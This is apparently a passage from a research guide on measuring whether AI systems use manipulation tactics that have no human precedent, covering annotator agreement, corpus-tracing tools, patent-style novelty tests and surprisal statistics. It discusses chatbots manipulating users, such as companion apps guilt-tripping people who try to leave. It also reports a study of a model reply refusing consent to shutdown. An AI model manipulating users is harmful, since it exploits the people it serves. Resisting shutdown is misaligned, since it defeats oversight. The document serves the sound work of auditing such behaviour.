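They agree on 8 + 968 = 976 items, so raw agreement is 97.6%. By chance, they would both flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the items and both leave 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 unflagged, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.9608. Kappa is therefore (0.976 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.39.

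The two figures differ so much because nearly all the raw agreement is on ordinary items that neither expert flagged. Raw agreement would still be 96% if the experts hadn't agreed on a single unlisted item. If each expert had applied the label to half the items, the same 97.6% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.95.

The flags have some value even with a kappa of 0.39. The experts agreed on eight unlisted items, when by chance they would have agreed on less than one. But they agreed on only a quarter of the 32 items that at least one of them flagged. A kappa of 0.39 also isn't unusually low for this kind of work. When two of the researchers in the study by Smith and colleagues labelled 100 replies for manipulation, their kappas ranged from 0.352 to 0.486, even though they were looking for tactics already on a list.

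Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently so that a rare label doesn't lower the score as much. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* reports AC1 because some of its tactics are much rarer than others. In the example above, AC1 would be about 0.98, and it would still be about 0.96 if the experts hadn't agreed on a single unlisted item, so it is a poor choice when the rare label is the one that matters. Whichever statistic analysts use, they should also publish the four counts in the table.

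Agreement between the experts in *Spontaneous Persuasion* seems to have suffered from the same problem. Two of them labelled 53 model replies, and Poungpeth and colleagues report two versions of kappa. The micro-averaged version was 0.847, but it pools all the decisions, so common techniques dominate it. The macro-averaged version, which averages the kappas for each technique and so gives rare techniques as much weight as common ones, was only 0.597.

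The gap suggests that the experts agreed less about rare techniques, though 53 replies are too few to be sure. If one expert saw a technique once and the other never did, its kappa would be 0 even though they agreed on 52 of the 53 replies. For 65 human comments the two versions were almost equal (0.912 and 0.906), so rare techniques aren't always hard to agree about. The experts met to resolve their disagreements, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the figures describe their labels before or after they met. Agreement about "unlisted" would probably be lower still, because a listed technique comes with a definition.

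Sometimes labellers find no examples of a tactic. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that in a test on 75 product descriptions, neither people nor language models found any cases of "negative fabrication", so the test doesn't show whether they would have recognised one.

The analysts should send all 32 flagged items to the second panel, not just the eight on which the experts agreed. A false alarm takes up some of the panel's time, but the panel will never see a tactic that the analysts have already thrown out.

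### Hindsight and the limits of expertise

An expert may call a tactic unlisted only because they haven't come across it. The experts therefore shouldn't settle the final verdict by majority vote, because one expert who can name a good precedent outweighs nine who don't know of any.

Experts with similar careers also tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. The outside experts who labelled examples for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* were university professors, who know the published research but may never have sold anything door to door. Adding one experienced salesperson would fill more of these gaps than adding more professors.

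Analysts can measure these gaps by planting tactics whose history they know, such as tricks from old police manuals or con artists' memoirs. If the second panel can't place three out of ten planted tactics, its failure to place an AI system's tactic is weak evidence that the tactic is new. When a label has no cases, planted examples also show whether the experts would have recognised one.

Hindsight can bias experts' judgments in either direction. An expert who knows that a message changed someone's mind may think it was more ingenious than it was, while an expert who has just heard a precedent may feel that the tactic was obvious all along. The analysts should therefore hide the outcome of each conversation and collect every judgment in writing before the experts talk to one another. They should also ask for a specific, dated precedent with the same steps, since a remark like "people have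 always played on curiosity" is too broad to count.

The second panel shouldn't see the labels that the first panel considered, because it is easier to accept a suggested label than to think of one. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, a study of open appeals for charity, an expert reviewed 100 labels from a language model and confirmed 84. Yet three annotators using the same list of 41 strategies all chose the same one only 34.1% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast suggests that confirming a label is a much weaker test than choosing it independently.

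### Language models as annotators

Experts rarely have time to read thousands of transcripts, so researchers often have a language model do most of the labelling. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, the experts labelled 118 items and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest. When Poungpeth and colleagues compared its labels for model turns with the experts', only 58.3% of the techniques it named matched one that either expert had found. This matters most for the count of 35 techniques, because one mistaken label among 7,657 turns can add a technique to the total.

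Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five models in the audit, and its prompt identified the turns as an AI model's replies, so its labelling wasn't blind. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) avoided part of this problem by using Gemini 2.5 Pro to label conversations with GPT-4o, a model from a different company. Gemini's labels matched human labels 92.1% of the time and a second human coder's labels 90.1% of the time. Those are good results for common categories, but agreement can be this high even when labelling fails completely on a rare one.

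Accuracy also depends heavily on how hard the examples are. The language model that counted cues in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* was right about 94.8% of clear examples but only 57.3% of a harder set. The researchers then compared experts, laypeople and the model on a few of the hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.15 between the experts and the model and −0.046 between the experts and the laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had captured a more stable idea of the cues than laypeople had. But 0.15 is very low, and it may only show that everyone disagrees about borderline manipulation.

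Smith and colleagues got even worse results when they used a language model as a classifier. Its agreement with their own labels was barely above chance, with kappas between 0.010 and 0.106. They instead had their manipulative chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and used that choice as the label. This works well for showing warnings to users, but it can't identify tactics that aren't on the chatbot's list.

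Using several models doesn't solve the problem if analysts keep only the labels that all the models assign. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* used this rule because agreement was lower among its three models than among human annotators, particularly on subjective categories. The rule reduces false alarms, but it would discard an unusual tactic that only one model detected.

A language model is more useful for setting aside passages that contain only familiar tactics, so that experts can concentrate on the rest. The experts should then check a random sample of what it set aside. Suppose that a model sets aside 9,000 passages, and that experts read 300 of them and find no unlisted tactics. At the 95% confidence level, up to about 1% of the passages set aside, or about 90, could still contain an unlisted tactic.

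## Searching for human precedents

When experts flag a tactic they can't name, the second panel has to find out whether people used it before chatbots did. One good precedent is enough to show that they did, so the panel can start with the quickest kind of search and turn to slower ones only if that fails.

### Three stages of search

The panel first searches for the exact words, which takes seconds and may turn up a sales script or a scene from a novel that the model reproduced almost word for word. But the same words don't always mean the same tactic. A search for "one more thing" will find Columbo, the television detective who turns back at the door to ask a suspect a last question. He is the one leaving, whereas the companion app uses the line on somebody who is trying to leave.

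Next, the panel searches for passages with a similar meaning. Software can do this by converting each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. This search could match the companion's farewell line with "Before you go, there's something I never told you." It works best for single messages, because a tactic that takes twenty turns may not appear in any single passage.

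In the third stage, the panel ignores the wording and searches for the mechanism and the steps. Different professions have different names for the same trick, so the panel has to restate the description in several vocabularies. For the farewell hook, these might include:

| Vocabulary | Search terms | What they lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Curiosity, information gap | Experiments on why people want missing information |
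| Storytelling | Cliffhanger | Scheherazade, who breaks off her story at dawn so that the king will let her live to finish it |
| Web design | Exit-intent pop-up | Messages that appear when a visitor moves the cursor to close a page |
| Psychotherapy | Doorknob comment | Patients who mention something important just as the session ends |

The closest match is the pop-up that online shops show customers who are about to leave. Shops were using these well before the end of 2022, and a pop-up that hints at a surprise follows nearly the same steps as the hook. Someone who searched only the psychology literature would probably miss this precedent. The doorknob comment is a weaker match because the patient may simply have needed the whole hour to find the courage to speak.

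### Where to look

If the developer has published the model's training text, the panel should search that first, because a match there may also show where the model learned the tactic. Most commercial developers don't publish it, so the panel will usually have to search open collections of web text instead.

Court records are useful because witnesses describe what the con artist said, in order and with dates. But they mostly cover people who broke the law and got caught, so they rarely include everyday tactics such as guilt-tripping. Disputes over wills are an exception, since a judge may have to work out how a carer persuaded a dying man to change his will. Fraud manuals and con artists' memoirs describe the method from the manipulator's side, though con artists may exaggerate in their memoirs. Propaganda archives contain dated leaflets and sometimes the instructions behind them. They are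 more useful for studying tactics aimed at crowds than those used in private conversations.

Fiction may be the fullest record of how people manipulate their friends and families. In *Othello*, Iago hints at a suspicion and refuses to explain it until Othello demands to hear it. But a precedent is a documented case of someone using the tactic, and a scene in a play shows only that somebody thought of it. The panel should treat fiction as a lead and look for a real case.

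### What corpus-tracing tools can find

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine for exact phrases in 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from four open collections of text. Its index lists every position in the text, in alphabetical order of the words that follow. All the occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to one another, and the engine can count them by finding only the first and the last. Counting a phrase in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The engine can also find documents that contain several phrases, such as "before you go" together with either "secret" or "never told you". *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index, which makes it practical to search even larger collections.

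Short matches mean very little, because people constantly reuse one another's phrases. Liu and colleagues tested their engine on human writing that they had screened for overlap with the collection. For the median token, the six tokens before it still appeared somewhere in the collection in the same order. A six-word match between a chatbot's message and an old sales letter may therefore be a coincidence.

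OLMoTrace, a tool built on infini-gram, starts from a model's reply instead of a phrase chosen by the analyst. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The tool finds stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the training data and keeps those that are long and contain uncommon words (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens and took about 4.5 seconds per reply in a test on 98 conversations. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool traced the line "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits.

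OLMoTrace has two weaknesses as a detector of tactics. Each matching stretch has to fit within one sentence, while most tactics take several, and small changes break the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure based on how high the true source ranked. Changing the names and the sum of money in a con artist's script would cause the same problem.

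If a tool finds no match, the wording is unusual, but the idea may still be familiar. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in human and AI fiction. To count as creative, an expression had to make sense as well as seem original. About 91% of ratings for the quarter of expressions with the most unusual wording fell short of that standard. One that failed was a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs". About a quarter of the expressions that writers found creative had more ordinary wording than average. Creativity in fiction isn't the same as novelty in manipulation, but these results suggest that measuring how rare the wording is can't adequately replace reading the passage.

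*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) measures how much of a text someone could rebuild from snippets on the web, counting passages that are similar in meaning as well as identical ones. This is closer to a test for recombination, but it still compares pieces of text. It could miss a new tactic if a chatbot used only borrowed sentences but put them in an order that nobody had used to manipulate anyone.

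### Comparing is easier than finding

Something that seems new can turn out to have a precedent once someone searches properly. The best evidence comes from Gupta and Pruthi, whose experts traced about a quarter of a set of AI-written research documents to earlier work, or 36% if we include matches that the original researchers hadn't confirmed. But people who expect to find a source can also see one that isn't there. In four cases, the original researchers lowered the expert's similarity score by at least two points out of five.

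One of the copied proposals described a "resonance graph", which was called a "weighted adjacency matrix" in the earlier paper. The method was the same, but anyone who searched for the new term would have missed the source. The experts who first rated the proposal for novelty didn't notice the match.

Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and asked two language models to detect the copying.

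| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The disguised version and the source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The disguised version and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The disguised version alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised the copying when they had both documents, so the hard part was finding the source. (GPT-4o's 32.7% probably overstates its ability, since it had written the disguised versions itself.) Two specialised tools, OpenScholar and the plagiarism checker Turnitin, caught none of the 36 disguised papers the researchers gave them.

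Precedents for a manipulation tactic are probably harder to find than precedents for a research idea. Scientific papers have titles, dates and abstracts, and most are in searchable databases, while a good sales trick may be passed on only by one salesperson teaching another. A panel that studies manipulation should therefore spend most of its time looking for possible precedents, especially by describing the tactic in different terms. Once it finds one, the comparison should be fairly quick.

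### Did the model learn it from the precedent?

A precedent shows that people have used a tactic, but not that the model learned it from them. The model might have found the tactic by trial and error during reinforcement learning. Even a match in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned the tactic there, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating OLMoTrace's matches as causes of a model's output. The tactic's origin doesn't affect whether it is new, but a developer who wants to get rid of it needs to know where it came from. Removing fraud manuals from the training data won't help if the cause was a reward for engagement.

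Influence functions are a way of estimating the effect of a particular training passage. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, ask how a model's behaviour would change if a given passage appeared in the training data one more time. Retraining a large model for every passage would cost far too much, so they estimate the answer from the model as it is:

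$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Here *z* is the training passage, *θ* stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and *f* measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular guilt trip. *L* measures how badly the model predicts the passage, so its gradient, ∇*L*, shows how learning from the passage would change the parameters. *H*, the Hessian, describes how much each change would worsen predictions on the rest of the training data. ∇*f* shows how the behaviour changes with the parameters. If the result is positive, an extra copy of the passage should make the guilt trip more likely.

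Grosse and colleagues applied the method to a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages, including one about Anglican churches in the American colonies, merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage came from a novel in which HAL, a spaceship's computer, asks the departing crew why they can't stay. The researchers conclude that such role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar behaviour in the training data, not from sophisticated planning. A companion app's "Please don't leave" may have a similar origin, but checking would require access to the model and its training data. Influence was also spread over many passages, so looking for a single source of a tactic may be a mistake.

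Influence functions have serious limits. Grosse and colleagues studied only the first stage of training, so their results can't show whether rewards given later in training produced a behaviour. They could search only part of the training text, and their formula is a rough approximation for large language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most tests, partly because changing a model's parameters doesn't always produce a matching change in its behaviour.

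Changing the training data and retraining the model is a stronger test. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this to check how particular data affects the circuits that form inside a model. To study a manipulation tactic, researchers could remove every passage they suspect of teaching it, retrain a small model and see whether the model still uses the tactic. If it does, the model didn't need those passages to learn the tactic.

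### The patent examiner's two tests

When a search finds a possible precedent, the panel has to decide whether it is the same tactic or contains only parts of it. Patent examiners use two tests to make a similar decision when they compare an invention with earlier work.

According to a copy of the US patent examiner's manual from BlueIron IP, a patent firm, an invention lacks novelty only if a single earlier source contains every element of it in the same arrangement, though the wording can differ. vLex's *Chapter §7.02 Anticipation* gives the example of a widget whose parts appear in two sources, which counts as novel because neither source has all of them. By this standard, an AI system's tactic is already known if a memoir describes the same steps in the same order, working through the same mechanism.

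An earlier source can be a precedent even if it doesn't explain why the tactic works. USPTO's *vILT Combined 102 and 103 Workshop DEC2018* (2018), a set of training slides for US patent examiners, discusses two sources, one that describes treating inflammation with a drug and one that shows how the drug works. The first counts as a precedent on its own, and the second can be newer than the invention. Similarly, a con artist's memoir from the 1930s can be a precedent for a tactic that psychologists explained fifty years later.

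BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 2131.01 — Multiple Reference 35 U.S.C. 102 Rejections* explains that patent examiners may also cite extra sources to prove that the main one is an "enabled disclosure", meaning that a skilled reader could carry out what it describes. A panel that finds a con in a novel could similarly look for evidence that the con would work on real people.

If the elements appear only in separate sources, the tactic may be a recombination, and the examiner's second test is whether combining them was obvious. Under USPTO's *Examples of Basic Requirements of a Prima Facie Case of Obviousness* (2024), an examiner has to show that all the elements were known, that a person of ordinary skill could have combined them by known methods, that each does the same job as before, and that the result was predictable. The US Supreme Court found it obvious to attach a heater to a paving machine because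 the heater worked just as well separately. But it ruled that a battery running on plain or salt water was not obvious, even though both electrode materials were familiar, because earlier work had suggested that such batteries were impractical.

European patent examiners ask whether the parts produce something together that they don't produce separately. *Chapter VII* of the European Patent Office's guidelines gives an example of an obvious combination, a sausage machine that consists of a known mincer next to a known filler. *GL G VIIA 2 Obvious combination of features?*, a copy of the guidelines at xepc.eu, contrasts this with a painkiller that became stronger when mixed with a tranquilliser, although the tranquilliser seemed to have no painkilling effect of its own.

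An experiment could apply this test to the hypothetical chatbot that gets a user to write down reasons for a purchase and later quotes them back as a stranger's advice. Suppose 10% of people normally buy the product, 13% buy it after writing down reasons, and 14% buy it after reading a stranger's advice that is worded differently from their own reasons. If 17% buy when the chatbot combines the two, the gains of 3 and 4 points have added up, as in the sausage machine. If 30% buy, the combination has an effect of its own, perhaps because people trust a stranger who thinks exactly as they do. The tactic is a recombination in both cases, because no single source contains the whole arrangement. The obviousness test helps show how surprising that recombination is.

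With a large enough library, a panel can assemble almost any tactic from pieces of old ones. xepc.eu's *CLR I D 9.2.1 Existence of a combination invention* reports a European patent decision on this problem. When an argument relies on many sources, the examiner should guard against hindsight by asking why a skilled person who didn't know of the invention would have combined those particular ones.

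The analogy with patents fails in several places. A patent applicant lists the elements of the invention, but nobody does this for a chatbot's tactic, so the panel has to divide the tactic up itself. If it uses small enough pieces, it can make anything look like a recombination. Inventors also publish their work to get credit or protection, while manipulators have good reasons to hide theirs, so the record of past manipulation is much less complete. Finally, a heater does the same thing on every paving machine, but people vary so much that a strict panel might call nearly every combination of tactics unpredictable. The panel would do better to ask whether an experienced manipulator would have expected the combination to work.

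Under US patent law, missing evidence helps the applicant, because an examiner who can't make the required findings can't reject the invention on that ground. A panel that studies manipulation has no reason to presume that a tactic is new when the evidence of a human precedent is incomplete.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search for a human precedent is weak evidence that a tactic is new, because searches often miss precedents that exist. Suppose experts flag 1,000 tactics, 950 of which have a human precedent. Suppose also that the panel finds an existing precedent 68.5% of the time, the rate GPT-4o achieved with a search engine, and never accepts a false one. The panel will miss about 299 of the 950 precedents. Adding the 50 tactics that have no precedent gives about 349 failed searches, and a precedent exists in about 86% of them.

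A second search with the same success rate would reduce that share to 65%, but only if its failures were independent of the first search's failures. They probably wouldn't be, since a trick that nobody wrote down is hard to find by any method. If a search has no chance of finding a precedent, its failure provides no evidence, and Turnitin seems close to this case with disguised papers.

Even when the panel can't settle individual cases, analysts can use statistics to learn something from a whole batch of tactics. People also use tactics that aren't in any given catalogue, so the number of uncatalogued AI tactics means little until analysts know how many to expect from people. The Good-Turing estimate provides that number by estimating the total probability of all the types that a sample doesn't contain, which *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*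 (2023) calls the missing mass. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) connects it with their attempts to break the Enigma cipher.

To use it, analysts collect instances of human manipulation, label each one with a type of tactic, and count the types that appear exactly once. They then divide that count by the number of instances. With 2,000 human instances and 14 types seen once, the estimate is:

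$$\hat{M} = \frac{K_1}{n} = \frac{14}{2000} = 0.007$$

About 0.7% of further human instances should therefore belong to types that aren't in the catalogue. If we remove one of the 2,000 instances at random, there is a 14 in 2,000 chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 1,999, and each new instance is in much the same position as the one removed.

If AI systems drew on the same tactics as people and used them equally often, about 14 of 2,000 AI instances should be uncatalogued. A count would start to be notable at roughly 25, which is two standard deviations above 14. The AI count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.7 (the square root of 14), and the estimate of 14 is at least as uncertain, so the combined standard deviation is about 5.3.

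This calculation assumes that the human and AI instances come from the same kinds of task, go through the same blind labelling, and are sorted into equally fine categories. If labellers split the guilt trip into ten varieties, more types will appear only once. With 50 such types instead of 14, the estimate would be 2.5%, and 50 uncatalogued AI instances would match the expected number. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) adds that no estimator of the missing mass is reliable for every possible distribution, so the method can fail for some distributions of human tactics.

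Even if all the assumptions hold, 50 uncatalogued instances wouldn't prove that any tactic was new. A tactic that people use once in 10,000 instances has about an 82% chance of being absent from a sample of 2,000. If a model uses that tactic every day, the count will be high even though the tactic is old. A model with only 12 uncatalogued instances might still have used a tactic that no human ever has. The estimate applies to the unseen types as a group, so it can justify a more thorough search but can't identify which tactic to look for.

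The basic formula also assumes that each instance has one label and is independent of the others. But real transcripts usually contain several tactics. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) provides a version for such samples, with a confidence interval that holds at any sample size. Independence is harder to ensure with AI systems, because one model can repeat itself in thousands of conversations. If all 50 uncatalogued instances are the same farewell line from the same app, they are one unfamiliar tactic, so analysts should report the number of different tactics as well as the number of instances.

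## Measuring how unlikely a move is for a human

When a search finds no precedent for a tactic, analysts can still estimate how likely a person would have been to use it. They need a model of human behaviour that gives a probability to each move a person might make in a given situation. The surprisal of a move is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$s(a \mid x) = -\log_2 p_H(a \mid x)$$

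Here *a* is the move, *x* is the situation and *p<sub>H</sub>* is the probability according to the human model. Base-2 logarithms give the surprisal in bits. A move that people make half the time has a surprisal of 1 bit, and every halving of the probability adds another bit.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. According to a post by Google, the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was 1 in 10,000. That is a surprisal of about 13.3 bits, slightly more than that of tossing 13 heads in a row.

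An estimate like this was possible because AlphaGo contained a model of human play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network trained to predict experts' moves on 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network assigns a probability to every legal move, of which there are about 250 in a typical position. On positions outside its training data, its most probable move matched the expert's 57.0% of the time. For a slightly less accurate version, *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) reports that the five most probable moves included the expert's almost 90% of the time.

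A second network estimated who would win. In the version that Silver and colleagues describe, the search favoured moves that the human model rated as likely, but this advantage shrank each time the search returned to the same move. A move that people would almost never play could still be chosen if it kept leading to good positions. AlphaGo therefore measured how likely a human was to play a move separately from how good the move was.

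A high surprisal doesn't prove that no human would make the move. According to the same post, Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and it led to his only win of the match.

People also make surprising moves more often than the figure suggests, because one position may offer many of them. If 200 of the 250 legal moves each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, a person will play one of those 200 about 2% of the time. If every position were like this, a player who made 100 moves in a game would make about two with a surprisal of 13.3 bits. Analysts can conclude little from an AI system's score until they know how often human experts score as high.

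### What conversation lacks

Go suits this measure unusually well. Unlike a conversation, it has rules that fix the legal moves, a board both players can see in full, an enormous record of human games and a clear winner.

A persuader can write anything, so any exact message is improbable, even an ordinary apology. If a language model assigns each word of a 20-word apology a probability of 1 in 10, the whole message has a surprisal of 66 bits, about five times that of move 37.

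Even in Go, almost every game looks new if analysts compare exact sequences. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. By move 21, 99% of opening sequences differed from every earlier game in the data. A model that predicts the next move avoids this problem by generalising from similar positions. For manipulation, analysts would have to define moves broadly enough that different messages can count as the same move.

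A persuader's situation is also harder to record than a Go player's. The board shows the whole Go position, but a transcript may leave out what the persuader knows about the target. For example, "You deserve better" looks like an odd thing to say until we learn that the target has just missed a promotion, when it becomes an obvious choice.

### Rare parts and rare pairings

An unlikely move can be unlikely because one of its parts is rare or because people rarely put the parts together. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, isolates the second reason. It compares how often two tactics occur together with how often they would if people chose each one independently:

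$$\text{PMI}(A,B) = \log_2 \frac{p(A,B)}{p(A)\,p(B)}$$

Suppose that guilt-tripping occurs in 20% of human cases and false urgency in 10%. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 2% of cases. If people combine them in only 0.1%, the PMI is log<sub>2</sub>(0.001/0.02), or about −4.3 bits, so the pairing is 20 times rarer than it would be by chance.

The surprisal of a pair equals the sum of the surprisals of its two parts minus their PMI. The table shows this calculation for the example and for a second pair, in which one of the tactics is itself very rare.

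| | Common parts, rare pairing | One rare part |
|---|---|---|
| First tactic | 20% (2.3 bits) | 20% (2.3 bits) |
| Second tactic | 10% (3.3 bits) | 0.01% (13.3 bits) |
| Both, if independent | 2% | 0.002% |
| Both, in the human record | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| PMI | −4.3 bits | 0 bits |
| Surprisal of the pair | 10.0 bits | 15.6 bits |

The pair with the rare part is more surprising, but the way its parts are combined adds nothing to the surprise. Analysts who see this pattern should examine the rare part, which might be a new kind of move. When the PMI is strongly negative and both parts are common, they should look for a recombination.

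These are only leads, since people have already used both pairs in the table. A true recombination never occurs in the human record, and the formula then breaks down because the PMI of a pair that never occurs together is minus infinity. *Why So Down?* (Salle and Villavicencio, 2019) explains this for pairs of words.

Whether such an absence means anything depends on how many cases analysts should have expected. If guilt-tripping and false urgency occurred independently, analysts would expect 40 of 2,000 human cases to combine them, so finding none would be strong evidence that people don't combine them freely. If the two tactics occurred in only 2% and 1% of cases, the expected number under independence would be 0.4, and a sample of 2,000 would contain none about 67% of the time.

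Small numbers can also make a pairing look conventional. If two tactics each occur once in 2,000 cases, and it happens to be the same case, their PMI is about +11 bits. *Beneath (or beyond) the surface* (2020), which extends PMI to sequences of several chords in music, warns that a single co-occurrence can produce a high score. *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (2022) suggests Bayesian estimates when counts are low. (The measure also has a practical use in drug-safety monitoring.)

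PMI ignores the amount of evidence, as *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) points out. PMI is −4.3 bits whether analysts find 2 combined cases where they expected 40 or 20 where they expected 400. A z-score, which divides the difference between the observed and expected counts by its standard deviation, is about −6 in the smaller sample and −19 in the larger.

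Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, used z-scores to find unusual combinations in 17.9 million papers. They counted how often papers cited each pair of journals together, then shuffled the citations at random without changing how many each paper made or received. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* was cited with *Experientia* far more often than in the shuffled data (a z-score of 21.55) and with *Life Sciences* far less often (−17.67). Combinations that sound unusual often weren't, as only 40.1% of journal pairs from different disciplines were cited together less often than chance in the 1990s.

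A similar shuffle would give a fairer baseline for tactics than assuming they occur independently. If people use guilt mostly on relatives and false urgency mostly on customers, the two will rarely appear together, even if nobody would find the combination strange. Analysts can allow for this by shuffling tactics only among transcripts of the same kind, without changing the number of tactics in each transcript or the total for each tactic. To study order, they would count "guilt, then urgency" separately from "urgency, then guilt".

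Uzzi and colleagues also scored each paper twice, once by its median pair and once by the pair at its 10th percentile, because an average can hide a few odd pairs. Of the papers whose pairs were highly conventional apart from an unusual tail, 9.11% were among the most cited 5%, compared with 2.05% of papers with neither feature. Although citations are very different from manipulation, the scoring method carries over to transcripts, where thirty familiar pairings shouldn't hide one that nobody has seen before. Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) distinguish this kind of atypicality from disruption, which is about whether later work cites a paper instead of its predecessors. A new tactic could likewise be highly atypical and have no imitators.

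### Distance, classifiers and divergence

Embedding distance needs examples of human behaviour but no probabilities. The software that converts passages into lists of numbers can also calculate how far an AI system's message is from the nearest human one:

$$D(t) = \min_{h \in R} \left[1 - \cos\big(e(t), e(h)\big)\right]$$

Here *e(t)* is the embedding of the AI's message, *R* is the set of human examples, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A large distance means that no human example resembles the message in the respects the embedding captures, which usually include its topic. For example, a guilt trip about baking bread may be far from every guilt trip in *R* only because none of them mentions bread.

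*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) applies a more careful measure to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers represented each of AlphaZero's chess concepts as a direction in the program's internal space. They measured how accurately they could rebuild the concept from 17,184 positions in human games, and from the same number in AlphaZero's games. A concept passed the novelty test only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, however many components the researchers used to rebuild it.

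The researchers tested usefulness separately, by checking whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of the concept. That step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest. Four chess grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples of the final concepts. But the concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that went against human principles. A concept can fit human games poorly and still be a recombination, so a poor fit alone can't establish that a concept is new in kind.

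Analysts can also train a classifier to tell AI transcripts from human ones and test it on transcripts it hasn't seen. If it does better than chance, the two groups differ in some way, possibly only in their punctuation. Even a classifier that uses only tactics may be detecting ones that people also use, but less often. Suppose that people use a certain line in 1% of conversations and a chatbot uses it in 50%. Given equal numbers of human and chatbot conversations, one that contains the line has a 98% chance of being the chatbot's. But the line's surprisal for a human is only 6.6 bits, and precedents would be easy to find.

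Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the overall mix of tactics in two groups:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

*P<sub>i</sub>* is tactic *i*'s share of the tactics people use, *Q<sub>i</sub>* is its share of the tactics AI systems use, and *M<sub>i</sub>* is the average of the two. The result is 0 if people and AI systems use the same mix of tactics and 1 if they have no tactics in common.

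Divergence is a good measure of changes in how often tactics are used, but it detects new tactics poorly. If people use flattery 80% of the time and guilt 20%, and a chatbot does the reverse, the divergence is 0.28 although both use the same two tactics. If a chatbot copies the human mix except for one move in a thousand that no person has ever made, the divergence is only 0.0005. Poungpeth and colleagues report values of 0.15 to 0.22 between human replies and those of models given no instruction to persuade. These figures cover persuasion in general, not just manipulation, and could reflect only familiar techniques used in different proportions.

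### How the scores can mislead

The most common error is probably to mistake odd wording for an odd tactic. Suppose a familiar tactic adds 3 bits to a message's surprisal and a very rare one adds 13. The wording might add 60 bits to one message and 90 to another, a difference three times larger than the 10 bits analysts care about. Dividing by the number of words corrects for length but not for style, so a guilt trip written in an unusual style could still score higher than a new tactic in plain English.

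The opposite error, giving a high probability to a kind of thing that wasn't in the training data, is harder to notice. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) tested several kinds of image model trained on photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers, which weren't in their training data, than to photographs like those they were trained on. The same thing happened with other pairs of image collections. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), it happens particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

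A biased coin shows how this is possible. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. But so many other sequences contain a few tails that all heads comes up only about once in 38,000 sets of 100 tosses. Anyone who saw it should suspect that somebody had switched the coin.

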